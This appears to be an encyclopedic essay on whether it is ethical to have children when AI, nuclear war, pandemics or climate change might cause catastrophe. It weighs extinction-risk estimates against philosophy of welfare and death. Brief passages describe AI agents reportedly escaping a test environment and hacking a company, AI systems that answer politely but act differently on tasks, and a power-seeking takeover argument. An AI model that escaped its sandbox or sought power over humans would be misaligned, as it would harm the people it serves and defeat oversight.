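# The ethics of having children under the risk of technological catastrophe

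## The decision and the ideas needed to judge it

The ethics of procreation is the branch of moral philosophy about when, if ever, people may create other people. Much of its literature concerns dangers peculiar to one family, such as an inherited disease. A narrower question, about dangers nearly everyone shares, is whether it is wrong, or just unwise, to have a child when a technology might wreck the world the child would grow up in. People have asked this about nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and since September 2026 many have asked it about artificial intelligence. A *catastrophe* here is an event that kills or ruins the lives of a large share of humanity, whether or not the species survives. *Extinction risk* is the probability that all humans die within a stated period.

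The immediate cause was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a leading AI company, in the second week of that month, after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. AI researchers had given such warnings for years, but this time senior colleagues publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that concern increased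 with employees' seniority, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly and very soon, Chivers (2026) wrote in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous", and other critics suspected the companies of talking up their product, with Anthropic weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon is unlikely to have been marketing for them, since he had just quit and was accusing his former employers of recklessness, but that doesn't show he is right. A person's own probability of such a disaster is informally called *p(doom)*, and published figures range from almost zero to near certainty. The computer scientist Geoffrey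 Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, said that anyone who gives one is making a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

By the end of the month, the alarm had reached parents. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a report for CNN, described how Molly Kinder, a mother of three who researches AI's effect on jobs, came across the warnings just after hugging her four-year-old goodbye. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said. Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia, had thought for a long time about climate change before she had her son three and a half years ago. She had not considered superintelligent machines then, but now she thinks about them constantly, according to *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Haber Aktüel, 2026), a Turkish account of the same interviews. Black had carefully weighed the danger she knew about, and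 then a different one emerged. People decide to have a child based on the evidence they have at the time, and they live with that decision for decades while the evidence changes.

### The same question under earlier threats

Today's young generations are probably not the first to consider seriously whether to have children given the risk of catastrophe, although The Atlantic's *A World Without Children* (2021) suggested they were. In the 1980s, a couple asked their priest whether it was all right to have a child given the risk of nuclear war, and he said yes. Julia Wise, a friend of that child, tells the story in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), a post about her own family. She also quotes the novelist C. S. Lewis, who in 1948 listed "bathing the children" among the sensible things he hoped people would be doing if an atomic bomb came.

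Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) was the best-known book of the nuclear period to consider the unborn. Schell distinguished two losses that a full-scale nuclear war could bring: the death of everybody then alive, and a "second death", the loss of all the people who would otherwise have been born after them. He argued that humans, who had always been able to kill one another, could now for the first time end birth itself. He thought this danger made everyone, childless or not, a kind of parent to all future generations, responsible for seeing that they get to exist, but he did not infer that people should stop having children. A large part of the philosophy on this subject concerns a question his argument raises: if the loss of unborn people is part of what makes extinction so terrible, why would nothing be lost when a couple decides against creating one of them?

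Epidemics have tended to raise the question of when to have children. When the Zika virus, which can damage a foetus's brain, spread through Latin America in 2016, El Salvador's government advised women to delay pregnancy until 2018. Climate change has led some people to question whether to have children at all. In Britain, the musician Blythe Pepino started BirthStrike, whose members declared that they would not have children because of the ecological crisis. In the United States, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez asked in an Instagram video whether it was still okay to have them.

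Some people now count AI among the reasons not to have children. *Maybe Baby* (Oliver, November 2026) describes a couple who would be happy never to have grandchildren, partly because of war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Oliver asked them whether they really expected anything worse than the Black Death or the Second World War. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks the future looks unusually grim, but it is weaker against a risk of extinction, because both calamities left survivors who went on to have children. A commenter in a 2022 online discussion, *Is the AI timeline too short to have children*, pointed out that for millennia parents have had children knowing that they would suffer many things and then die. This shows that people can justifiably have a child without being certain that the child will live long, but it leaves open how much more than the ordinary risk they may accept.

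### Where the danger enters the decision

The risk of catastrophe can matter to the decision to have a child because of what may happen to the child, how the child's existence affects other people, and how parenthood affects the parents. These considerations call for different evidence, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

Wise's post is mostly about the child. She finds it clear that a reasonably happy life cut short is better for someone than never existing. When she asked her older children, they said they were glad to be alive even if humans do not last much longer, though their answer can't settle much because only people who exist can be asked. She acknowledges that her reasoning assumes the worst case is death, and that she has not worked out what to think if the worst case is a dystopia in which people go on living badly.

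The climate debate has relied much more on a child's effects on other people. A new person in a rich country burns fuel for a lifetime. Oliver cites an estimate that not having a child saves around sixty tonnes of carbon a year, but objects that it assumes the world never cleans up its energy. The carbon argument does not apply to AI, because one more baby does not noticeably raise the chance of an AI disaster. Nor could a newborn do much to prevent a disaster that came within ten years.

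Children take up their parents' time and money. Wise treats it as a separate question whether people whose work might reduce the danger should give up some of that work for a family. She thinks it is legitimate for people to make large personal decisions as they like, and also legitimate to care more about the work than about a fulfilled private life. Parents also fear for their children. One reader who replied to her post, the father of a three-month-old, had not anticipated how heavily it would weigh on him to want to give his daughter a good world and feel unable to ensure it.

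A couple can have a child now, wait, have fewer children than they had hoped for, adopt, or have none. KCRW's *Want kids but afraid of climate change?* includes a woman who had dreamed of having two children, now feels guilty about that, and has not ruled out having one. Each option addresses some worries but not others. Adoption adds nobody to the world's population, but the parents would face just as much grief if a catastrophe happened.

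### Wrong, bad and unwise

People often use "bad," "wrong" and "unwise" interchangeably when they argue about having children under the risk of catastrophe. An outcome is *bad* if a different outcome would have been better. An act is *wrong* if it violates a moral requirement. A choice is *unwise* if it serves the chooser's own aims poorly, given what they could have known at the time.

Whether a decision turns out badly, whether it is wrong and whether it is unwise are separate questions. Suppose a couple think carefully, have a daughter, and lose her at five to a virus that no one had foreseen. This is terrible for her and for them, but they did nothing wrong or foolish. A man who lies to his partner about contraception does wrong even if the resulting son has a very good life. And somebody who badly wants children, drops the idea after a frightening week of news and regrets it at fifty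 may have been unwise without wronging anybody. Ann Davidman, a therapist who counsels people undecided about parenthood, had this last danger in mind when she told O'Reilly (2019), for *To Have or Not to Have Children*, that trying to be honest about what you want while thinking about the climate crisis is like planting your feet in cement. She suggests that people work out what they want separately. They would then know what they would be giving up, though not whether having a child is permissible.

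Thinking a choice is wrong also does not by itself give anyone the right to prevent it. Most people accept this about broken promises between friends, and the case is much stronger here, because preventing a birth means taking control of somebody's body, as governments have done. American states sterilised tens of thousands of people under eugenic laws in the twentieth century, and Chinese officials enforced the one-child policy with fines and sometimes with forced abortions. In 1968, a United Nations conference in Tehran proclaimed that parents have a basic right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have and when, which rules out force but leaves room for criticism.

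Social pressure falls somewhere in between. Wise thinks it would be corrosive if people working on AI risk came to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication. Conceivable Future, an American group that holds house parties where people talk about climate change and having children, asks guests not to judge one another. "We're not in the business of making an ethical determination," its co-founder Josephine Ferorelli says in Asparagus Magazine's *Does Climate Change Mean I Can't Have Kids?*. Not judging is a sensible rule for a meeting, but someone deciding whether to have children still needs a way to tell good reasons from bad ones.

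### Welfare, and who it is good for

*Welfare* is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in (pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge), but a rough notion is enough for most of this subject. A *life worth living* contains more good than bad for the person who lives it. A woman with chronic pain, close friends and work she likes very probably has one. An infant with a disease that brings a few years of distress and then death may not. A short life can be worth living if it contains ten happy years, even though losing the other seventy is a tragedy. Some philosophers hold that a *life worth starting* has to meet a higher standard, because a person's reasons to go on living are not in themselves reasons to create that person.

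Since nobody knows how a child's life will go, the arguments often use *expected welfare*, which is calculated by multiplying the welfare of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If a child has a 90% chance of a life worth 80 units and a 10% chance of one worth minus 20, the expected welfare is 72 minus 2, or 70. The units are invented, and the expected value can be good even when one of the possible outcomes is very bad.

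Value can also be either *person-affecting* or *impersonal*. It is person-affecting when an outcome is better *for* someone, as when a teacher spends an extra hour with a struggling pupil and the pupil benefits. If a couple have a happy child instead of having none, the world contains more happiness, but it is odd to say that they made things better for the child, who would not otherwise have existed. If the outcome is still better, simply as a way for the world to be, its value is impersonal.

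The difference matters because of a puzzle that the British philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a poor start, with lifelong effects, though the life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she could have given a child a much better start. But that child would have come from a different egg and sperm, and so would have been a different person. This undermines the natural objection that she should have waited for her child's sake. If the actual child's life is worth 40 units and the later child's would have been worth 70, waiting would not have raised anyone from 40 to 70. A different person would have existed instead, and the actual child, who is glad to be alive, can hardly complain about having been born. This is the *non-identity problem*: a choice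 that also decides who will exist seems to harm nobody, as long as the people it creates have lives worth living.

Parfit still thought the girl had a reason to wait, though an impersonal one that does not depend on anyone being harmed. He proposed that when the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those who exist have a lower quality of life than the people who would have existed instead.

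A couple who put off conceiving from 2027 to 2032, to see whether anyone learns to control advanced AI, are in a similar position to the girl. Waiting does not benefit the child they would have had in 2027, because that child will never exist, but on Parfit's principle they may still do better to wait if a child born later would have better prospects. The principle does not cover the choice most worried couples have in mind, between one child and none, because that choice changes the number of people. Adoption avoids the problem because the child already exists and can be made better off than they would otherwise have been. Tom Elliott, an adoptive father, told KCRW about "helping a child who was already on the planet". Kinder's four-year-old can also benefit in this way if her mother does anything that makes AI safer.

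Three positions dominate the debate. *Anti-natalism* is the view that it is always, or nearly always, wrong to have children. The *person-affecting view* is that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse, or bad, for someone who exists in some relevant outcome. The *total view* is that an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it, so adding a happy life makes it better. The strictest anti-natalists have little use for an estimate of the danger from AI because they have already ruled out having children, but everyone else needs to know roughly how large the danger is.

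## Estimating the risk a child would face

A reported 10% chance that AI will kill everyone applies to a particular event and period, though people who repeat the figure often leave out one or the other. A parent can't infer from the figure alone that a baby born next year has a 10% chance of dying that way. To estimate the child's risk, the parent also has to know what event the forecast covers, by what date, whether the danger then passes, and how many of the people alive would die.

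### From a headline to a childhood

Hubinger's figure of over 10% is a useful starting point because it covers both a specific event, human extinction, and a specific period, which Shendruk (2026) quotes in *Stop trusting the extinction math* as "within the next decade". That decade ends in September 2036, when a child born in the summer of 2027 would be nine. If we take the figure as exactly 10%, her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by that age is about 10%. Every other child faces the same risk, and either all of them die this way or none do.

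Any estimate of the risk after 2036 depends on an assumption about how the danger changes over time. If the danger is the same every year and the chance of catastrophe in a decade is $p$, the chance of one within $n$ years is $1-(1-p)^{n/10}$. At 10% a decade, this gives 1.05% for a single year and about 17% by a child's eighteenth birthday. If the whole danger instead falls in her first ten years, her cumulative risk reaches 10% by age ten and stays at 10% for the rest of her life.

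| Risk per decade | Risk per year | By age 18, if the danger persists | By age 80, if the danger persists | If only the first decade is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 1.8% | 7.7% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 17% | 57% | 10% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 71% | 99.6% | 50% |

A constant risk fits nuclear war fairly well, since the weapons have existed for about eighty years and getting through one decade does little to make the next one safer. Most people who worry about AI instead imagine that somebody will at some point build a superintelligence, and that people will either keep control of it or lose it. Someone who says 10% may mean that such systems have a one in ten chance of being deadly and are otherwise harmless, in which case the risk never rises above 10%, however long the child lives. Axios wrote that, inside an AI lab, the number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. So "10%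 a decade" doesn't necessarily mean a 17% risk, and it probably doesn't mean a 57% risk by age 80.

For a catastrophe short of extinction, a child's risk of dying is the probability of the event multiplied by the chance that it would kill her. If a war killed a fifth of humanity and she were no more exposed than other people, that chance would be about one fifth. She would be four times as likely to survive the war and live in its aftermath as to die in it.

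### What the published figures refer to

Few forecasters have been as specific as Hubinger. These are some of the best-known figures:

| Person | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | the decade from September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | the coming decades |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 10–25% | something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | no period |
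| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% | AI wipes out humanity | the next hundred years |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | under 0.01% | "doom", loosely defined | no period |

The catastrophe Amodei describes could happen without human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives his wording as "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He later told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A parent who took that 25% as a child's chance of dying would be assuming something he didn't say.

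The figures for LeCun and Yampolskiy appear in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which also warns that people use "doom" to mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. Even one person's estimate can be hard to determine. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Hinton's as 50%, not 10% to 20%. Hinton has said that his own hunch was above 50% and that he lowers it because colleagues he respects disagree, so both figures reflect his views in a way. Shendruk restated Hubinger's "next decade" as "by 2030", which would more than double the implied yearly risk.

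Several other researchers gave high figures this autumn. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gave about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. These researchers know the technology well, but they also chose careers in AI safety, usually because they already thought the danger was large.

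### Surveys and forecasting panels

Surveys should help with that problem, but their results depend heavily on who is asked. The organisers of the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Other wordings of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put almost the same question to their audience, the mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap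 to who had chosen to attend.

More recent surveys of researchers don't settle the question or give parents a probability. Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in 2025 and concluded that they were not especially worried about an existential threat. A year later, over half the researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. Both results could be right, since a researcher can want a slowdown because of jobs, cyberattacks or the concentration of power.

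Some parents will ask a chatbot. In November 2026, Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, and almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. A parent who gets "about 10%" from three chatbots has therefore probably learned mostly what people have written about the risk.

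The most useful recent forecasts for a parent are in Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly. If progress is rapid, so that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%.

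A child born in 2027 would be three, 23 and 73 on those dates. Linear interpolation between the rapid-progress figures gives about a 4% chance of the catastrophe by her eighteenth birthday. If it killed a quarter of humanity, her own risk of dying in it would be around 1%. Hubinger's figure implies at least ten times that risk in half the time.

The case for trusting one of these groups over the other is weak. The people inside the companies see unreleased systems, and the panel answered before the autumn's warnings. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two, and nobody has a track record on extinction. A similar disagreement appeared in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Shendruk notes that the general experts on existential risk had the highest median for AI-caused extinction by 2100, at 4.75%. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger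 et al., 2023), which reported the results, put the superforecasters' median at 0.38%. The two sides were paid to debate for months, but their forecasts hardly changed.

### Why people dispute the numbers

Hinton calls these figures wild guesses but still gives one. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate and that saying 1% would be silly. He also said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years and now thinks it may be ten years or less. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), that he was not forecasting anything and only wanted people to grasp that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of overturning.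 If the number is only meant to show that the danger is serious, it makes little sense to argue over whether a child's risk is 10% or 12%.

Shendruk goes further and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She is right that nobody has data on AI-caused extinction, whereas weather forecasters have physics and long records, and aviation analysts have a century of crashes to count. Averaging many hunches doesn't create data. But her objection applies equally to LeCun's figure of less than 0.01%, so it doesn't show that the risk is low. She also points out that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong, but nobody would be around to record a correct prediction.

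When risk estimates rest on arguments instead of data, the arguments need checking. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe has six steps: by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI that pursues goals; they will have strong incentives to do so; it will be much harder to build systems with the right goals than systems that merely look attractive to use; some of the flawed systems will seek power over humans; this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all control; and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 26% chance of catastrophe. At 60% a step, the chance is below 5%, so moderate disagreement about each step can lead to very different estimates.

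Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the fourth step. Defenders usually argue that power helps with almost any goal, so almost any capable AI will pursue it. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems value power so much, and everything else so little, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. He thinks that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish this. Known examples of AI learning the wrong goal mostly involve simple systems, such as one that collected keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every human tumours to speed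 up cancer research, it refused and explained why.

Thorstad's point about degree is good, but the GPT-4o example is weak evidence, because a system can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when it has a task to finish. Hinton's recent example was a group of AI agents that broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hacking a company is far less serious than disempowering humanity, but it does show that polite refusals are not enough evidence of how a system will act. Even if Thorstad is entirely right, he has removed one reason for a high estimate but hasn't established a low one, because people could still use an obedient AI to make a weapon.

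In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss the popular complaint that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. They find little evidence for some critics' suggestion that fear of extinction caused the boom in AI investment; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. The complaint is mostly irrelevant to a parent, because a danger can be real even if it distracts politicians from other problems.

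### Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

The philosopher Toby Ord published the most widely quoted comparison of these dangers in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning extinction or a collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers. He put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. Natural events such as asteroids and supervolcanoes account for only about 1 in 10,000, according to New Space Economy's summary of his figures. If each risk is spread evenly over the century, the chance of such a catastrophe by a child's eighteenth birthday is roughly 0.6% from engineered pandemics and about 0.02% each from nuclear war and climate change.

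A nuclear war could be terrible for a child without causing human extinction, so the low estimate of extinction risk can understate the danger to a child. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance that nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%, and the chance that they cause extinction at about 0.07%. By these estimates, some people would very probably survive a nuclear catastrophe of that size. The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe of that size was only five or six times as likely as extinction caused by AI. They disagreed most with the experts about engineered pandemics, putting the chance of extinction at 0.01%, while the experts put it at 1%.

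In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* listed 17 global threats to health in this century. According to IFLScience's *Global Experts Identify 17 “Catastrophic” Threats To Human Health This Century* (2026), the commission considered two of them capable of causing extinction: nuclear war, mainly through the famine that might follow when particles in the upper atmosphere block sunlight, and the malicious use of AI, for instance to develop biological weapons. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) noted that the commission's members considered both unlikely, which more sensational headlines left out. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, adds that the commission saw climate breakdown as an extinction risk only in later centuries.

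For a child born now, climate change mostly threatens her quality of life, through heat, floods, expensive food and perhaps having to move. How badly it affects her will depend a great deal on where she lives and how much money her family has. This is still serious, but fearing that a child will grow up in a poorer and hotter country is different from fearing that she will die young in an extinction.

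Adding all these risks together would count some of them twice, because a plague that someone designed with the help of AI belongs under both AI and engineered pandemics. To avoid this, the 2026 panel also asked about a catastrophe from any cause. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert's estimate for 2100 is 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone.

### The risks children used to face

In *Infant and Child Death in the Human Environment of Evolutionary Adaptation* (2013), Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson gathered mortality figures from hunter-gatherer groups and historical societies. On average, about a quarter of infants died in their first year and nearly half of all children died before adulthood. The United Nations estimates that around 4% of children worldwide now die before they are fifteen, and below 1% in most rich countries.

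For a family in Denmark or Japan, a risk of 10% a decade, or about 17% by age 18, would far exceed all the ordinary dangers of childhood combined. It is also well under half the risk that parents accepted, or had no choice but to accept, for thousands of years. A child in a rich country who faced it would still be more likely to grow up than almost any child born before 1800.

This comparison shows that parents have brought children into such danger before, but it doesn't show that doing so is all right. Parents in 1700 had no reliable contraception and often needed children to support them in old age. They also lost children one at a time, and usually some siblings survived, whereas an extinction would kill the whole family.

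### What the outcomes would mean for the child

Estimates of extinction risk don't measure how the child's life would go before extinction, and estimates of "disempowerment" give little information about how her life would go afterwards. For the child, the possible futures fall into roughly five kinds.

A child might die suddenly, along with everyone else, after a childhood that was ordinary up to that day. A famine after a nuclear war, by contrast, could take months or years to kill everyone, and she would live through much of it.

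A child might survive a collapse that killed billions of people and live on in a poorer, more dangerous world, perhaps without her parents. Her life could still be largely happy, as many lives were after past wars and plagues, or it could have very little happiness in it.

A worse possibility is that the child's life would contain more suffering than good and that she could not escape it. A permanent and brutal dictatorship could produce lives like that. None of the forecasts above gives a separate probability for such a life. The median expert on the 2026 panel saw about a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. But that figure is hard to convert into a risk of lasting misery, because hundreds of millions of people already live under authoritarian governments and most of them probably have lives worth living.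 The 2023 survey's estimate for "severe disempowerment" is just as hard to convert, since humans who had lost control to machines might be wretched or quite comfortable.

By most published estimates, a child's most likely future is still an ordinary life, with school, work, friends, illness and old age. If AI goes well, the child might have a much longer or better life than anyone has had, for example because AI helps cure the diseases that kill most people now. A p(doom) does not include this possibility, and people who quote one rarely mention it.

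### The running case

A single numerical example makes it easier to compare moral arguments about such a child. In this example, the *running case*, she has a 10% chance of dying suddenly at about age ten in a human extinction, a 1% chance of a very bad life after a catastrophe that humanity survives, and an 89% chance of an ordinary good life of 80 years.

These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast of the risk to a real child. The 10% is close to Hubinger's figure and far above the 2026 panel's median. The 1% is made up to include the worst outcome without letting it dominate the example. The example also ignores accidents and ordinary illness, puts all the danger at one age, and leaves out the chance of a life much better than today's.

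Even if the very bad life counts for nothing, her average lifespan is a little over 72 years (10% of 10 years plus 89% of 80), close to today's global life expectancy at birth of about 73. But she would almost certainly not live to around 72, because she would have either about 10 years or about 80, apart from a 1% chance of something worse. Someone who thinks the danger of extinction is 1% can change the 89% to 98%, and someone who agrees with Irving can change it to 49%.

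## Judging whether a life that may be cut short is worth starting

If the child in the running case dies at ten, she loses about seventy good years, and nearly everyone would call that a terrible misfortune for her. Her death is so bad because her life was good and would have stayed good, so it is an odd reason to think that her parents harmed her by having her or that her life should never have begun.

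### What death takes from a child

Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for the person who dies, because once it happens there is nobody left for it to be bad for. Most philosophers now reply with the *deprivation account*, which holds that death is bad for someone because of the good life she would otherwise have had. It involves comparing two possible lives of the same person, the one that ends now and the one that would have continued. On the simplest version, death is bad for her by exactly as much as the longer life would have been better.

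That version gives sensible results for adults, since it makes death worse at 30 than at 90. But it also implies that the worst time to die is immediately after one begins to exist. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan finds it hard to believe that death is a greater misfortune for a 28-week-old foetus than for a teenager. He adds that the mistake can affect policy. The Global Burden of Disease study, which tracks death and illness worldwide, has counted lost years from birth in this way, and the method would prioritise saving some very premature babies over saving a larger number of ten-year-olds.

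Under McMahan's alternative, the *time-relative interest account*, how bad a death is depends on how much good life is lost and how strongly the individual who dies is connected to the later self who would have enjoyed it. These connections are psychological, and include memories, beliefs, intentions and traits of character. A foetus has almost no such connections to the adult it would become, so for the foetus, that adult's happiness is nearly like someone else's.

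McMahan gives no formula, but multiplying the two factors shows roughly how the account works. Suppose a newborn has 80 good years ahead and a connection to them of 0.05, a ten-year-old has 70 years and 0.8, and a seventy-year-old has 10 years and 1. With these invented figures, the misfortune of dying is 4 for the newborn, 56 for the ten-year-old and 10 for the seventy-year-old. On this account, the child in the running case would die at close to the worst possible age.

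McMahan's account measures what an individual has at stake at a particular time. He says explicitly that it does not measure how good whole lives are, so it doesn't imply that an earlier catastrophe would give a child a better life. Ten happy years are better than one, even though the death that ends them is a greater misfortune. Someone deciding whether to have a child needs to know how good the child's life would be, and the badness of the child's death is a poor guide to that.

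Both accounts compare a shorter life with a longer one, not with no life at all. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan holds that being created can be good or bad for someone but not better or worse for her. "Better" would imply that never existing would have been worse for her, but if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. On this view, a child who dies after ten good years has had something good and lost something much larger, but her parents did not make her worse off by creating her.

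The philosopher David Heyd goes further and denies that coming into existence can be good or bad for anyone. He thinks it makes little sense to resent one's parents for an unhappy life or to thank them for a happy one. If he were right, a child's own prospects would be irrelevant to the decision to have her. Tim Bayne, in *In Defence of Genethical Parity*, objects that it is wrong to knowingly create a child who will have a short life of unremitting pain, partly because of what that life is like for the child. This objection is convincing, and it matters here because some of the futures that parents fear would give a child such a life.

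The length of a life can still matter when parents choose between possible children, as Parfit's fourteen-year-old did. McMahan (2013) imagines a choice between creating one person who would live to 80 and a different person, equally well off while alive, who would live to 60. Creating the longer-lived person seems better, but this comparison between two good lives doesn't show that it would be bad to start the shorter one if there were no alternative child.

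### One standard or two

Someone could accept all of this and still think ten happy years are too few to justify creating a person. Like some other philosophers, David Benatar, the best-known anti-natalist, sets a higher standard for starting a life than for continuing it. In his example, most people think a life without a limb is well worth continuing, but many of them also think it better not to create someone who will lack one. "We require stronger justification for ending a life than for not starting one," he writes, in a passage Bayne quotes.

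The idea has some appeal in the case of a short life. Doctors should save a nine-year-old even if she would live only one more happy year, but few people would create a child to give her one happy year. The nine-year-old already has friends, plans and a wish to go on living, while before conception there is no child to have them.

Bayne thinks that defenders of two standards can't explain where the higher one lies. The philosopher Laura Purdy proposed that every child should have at least a normal opportunity for a good life. Bayne replies that, depending on what "normal" means, this standard implies that many of the world's children should never have been born. He adds that what is normal for humans has changed a great deal over the centuries. He also asks whether it would be wrong to create a person without a limb in a world where everyone lacked one.

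Whether a child has a normal opportunity for a good life is especially difficult to judge when all children share the danger. The child in the running case has a normal opportunity compared with other children born in 2027, a worse one than children born in the same country in 1990, and a far better one than children born in 1700. Judging her opportunity by what is normal requires choosing a comparison group, and it is hard to see what would make one choice correct.

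Bayne prefers a single standard, by which a life is worth starting or continuing if its goods outweigh its harms. He suspects that people who judge it wrong to create a child without a limb really think that the parents should have had a different child, or that it is unlucky to be born without a limb. Thinking that the child is unlucky to have been born at all is a different judgment. Most people would find it unreasonable for her to regret her birth, and Bayne argues that our view of creating her should match the view she could reasonably take of having been created.

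Bayne's hardest case comes from Saul Smilansky, who describes a concentration camp survivor looking back near the end of his life. The man feels that his life was worthwhile, but also that it might have been better never to have been born and so be spared what he went through. Bayne finds it difficult to see how anyone could consistently hold both attitudes towards a whole life. That seems too quick, because a man can value what he made of his life and still think that no one should have to live through such things. But the case supports a higher standard only for lives that contain horrors, so it doesn't apply to a happy childhood that ends suddenly.

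Benatar holds that a life containing any pain is not worth starting, which rules out having any child, whatever the risk from AI. He also thinks hunger, tiredness, illness and constant frustration make most lives much worse than the people living them believe. But this pessimism makes it harder to defend his distinction between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. He says death is bad because it deprives people of good things to come and because it annihilates them. If the years to come usually contain more bad than good, death usually deprives people of nothing worth having on balance, and he can appeal only to annihilation to explain why a life that wasn't worth starting is worth continuing.

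There may be a standard between Bayne's and Benatar's, but anyone who thinks ten happy years fall short of it needs to explain what those years lack.

### Whether a doomed childhood can be happy

The person who started the 2022 online discussion about AI and having children offered two explanations. The first was that childhood joy depends on hope for the future, so children without a future could not fully feel that joy. The second was that even if they were happy, their happiness would be false and meaningless because of what was about to happen.

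Several people drew on experience to reject the claim about hope. The parent of a toddler remembered being happy as a child because of books and games, without thinking about the future. Another contributor, who worked in AI safety and was very pessimistic about it, nearly took offence on children's behalf, because the claim treats a child's everyday experience as a lesser version of an adult's. They are surely right about four-year-olds, but less obviously right about fourteen-year-olds, who are choosing what to study and can read the news. Even if joy doesn't require hope, dread can spoil it, and a child who understood her parents' fears could have a much worse ten years than one who didn't.

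The usual answer to the claim about meaning was that every life ends and the universe will eventually run down, so if an ending made happiness empty, nobody's happiness would ever have been worth having. One contributor added that we should reject any idea of meaning that implies this. This answers people who think any ending destroys meaning, but not those who think our lives have meaning partly because other people will carry on after us, and there is a serious philosophical argument for that view.

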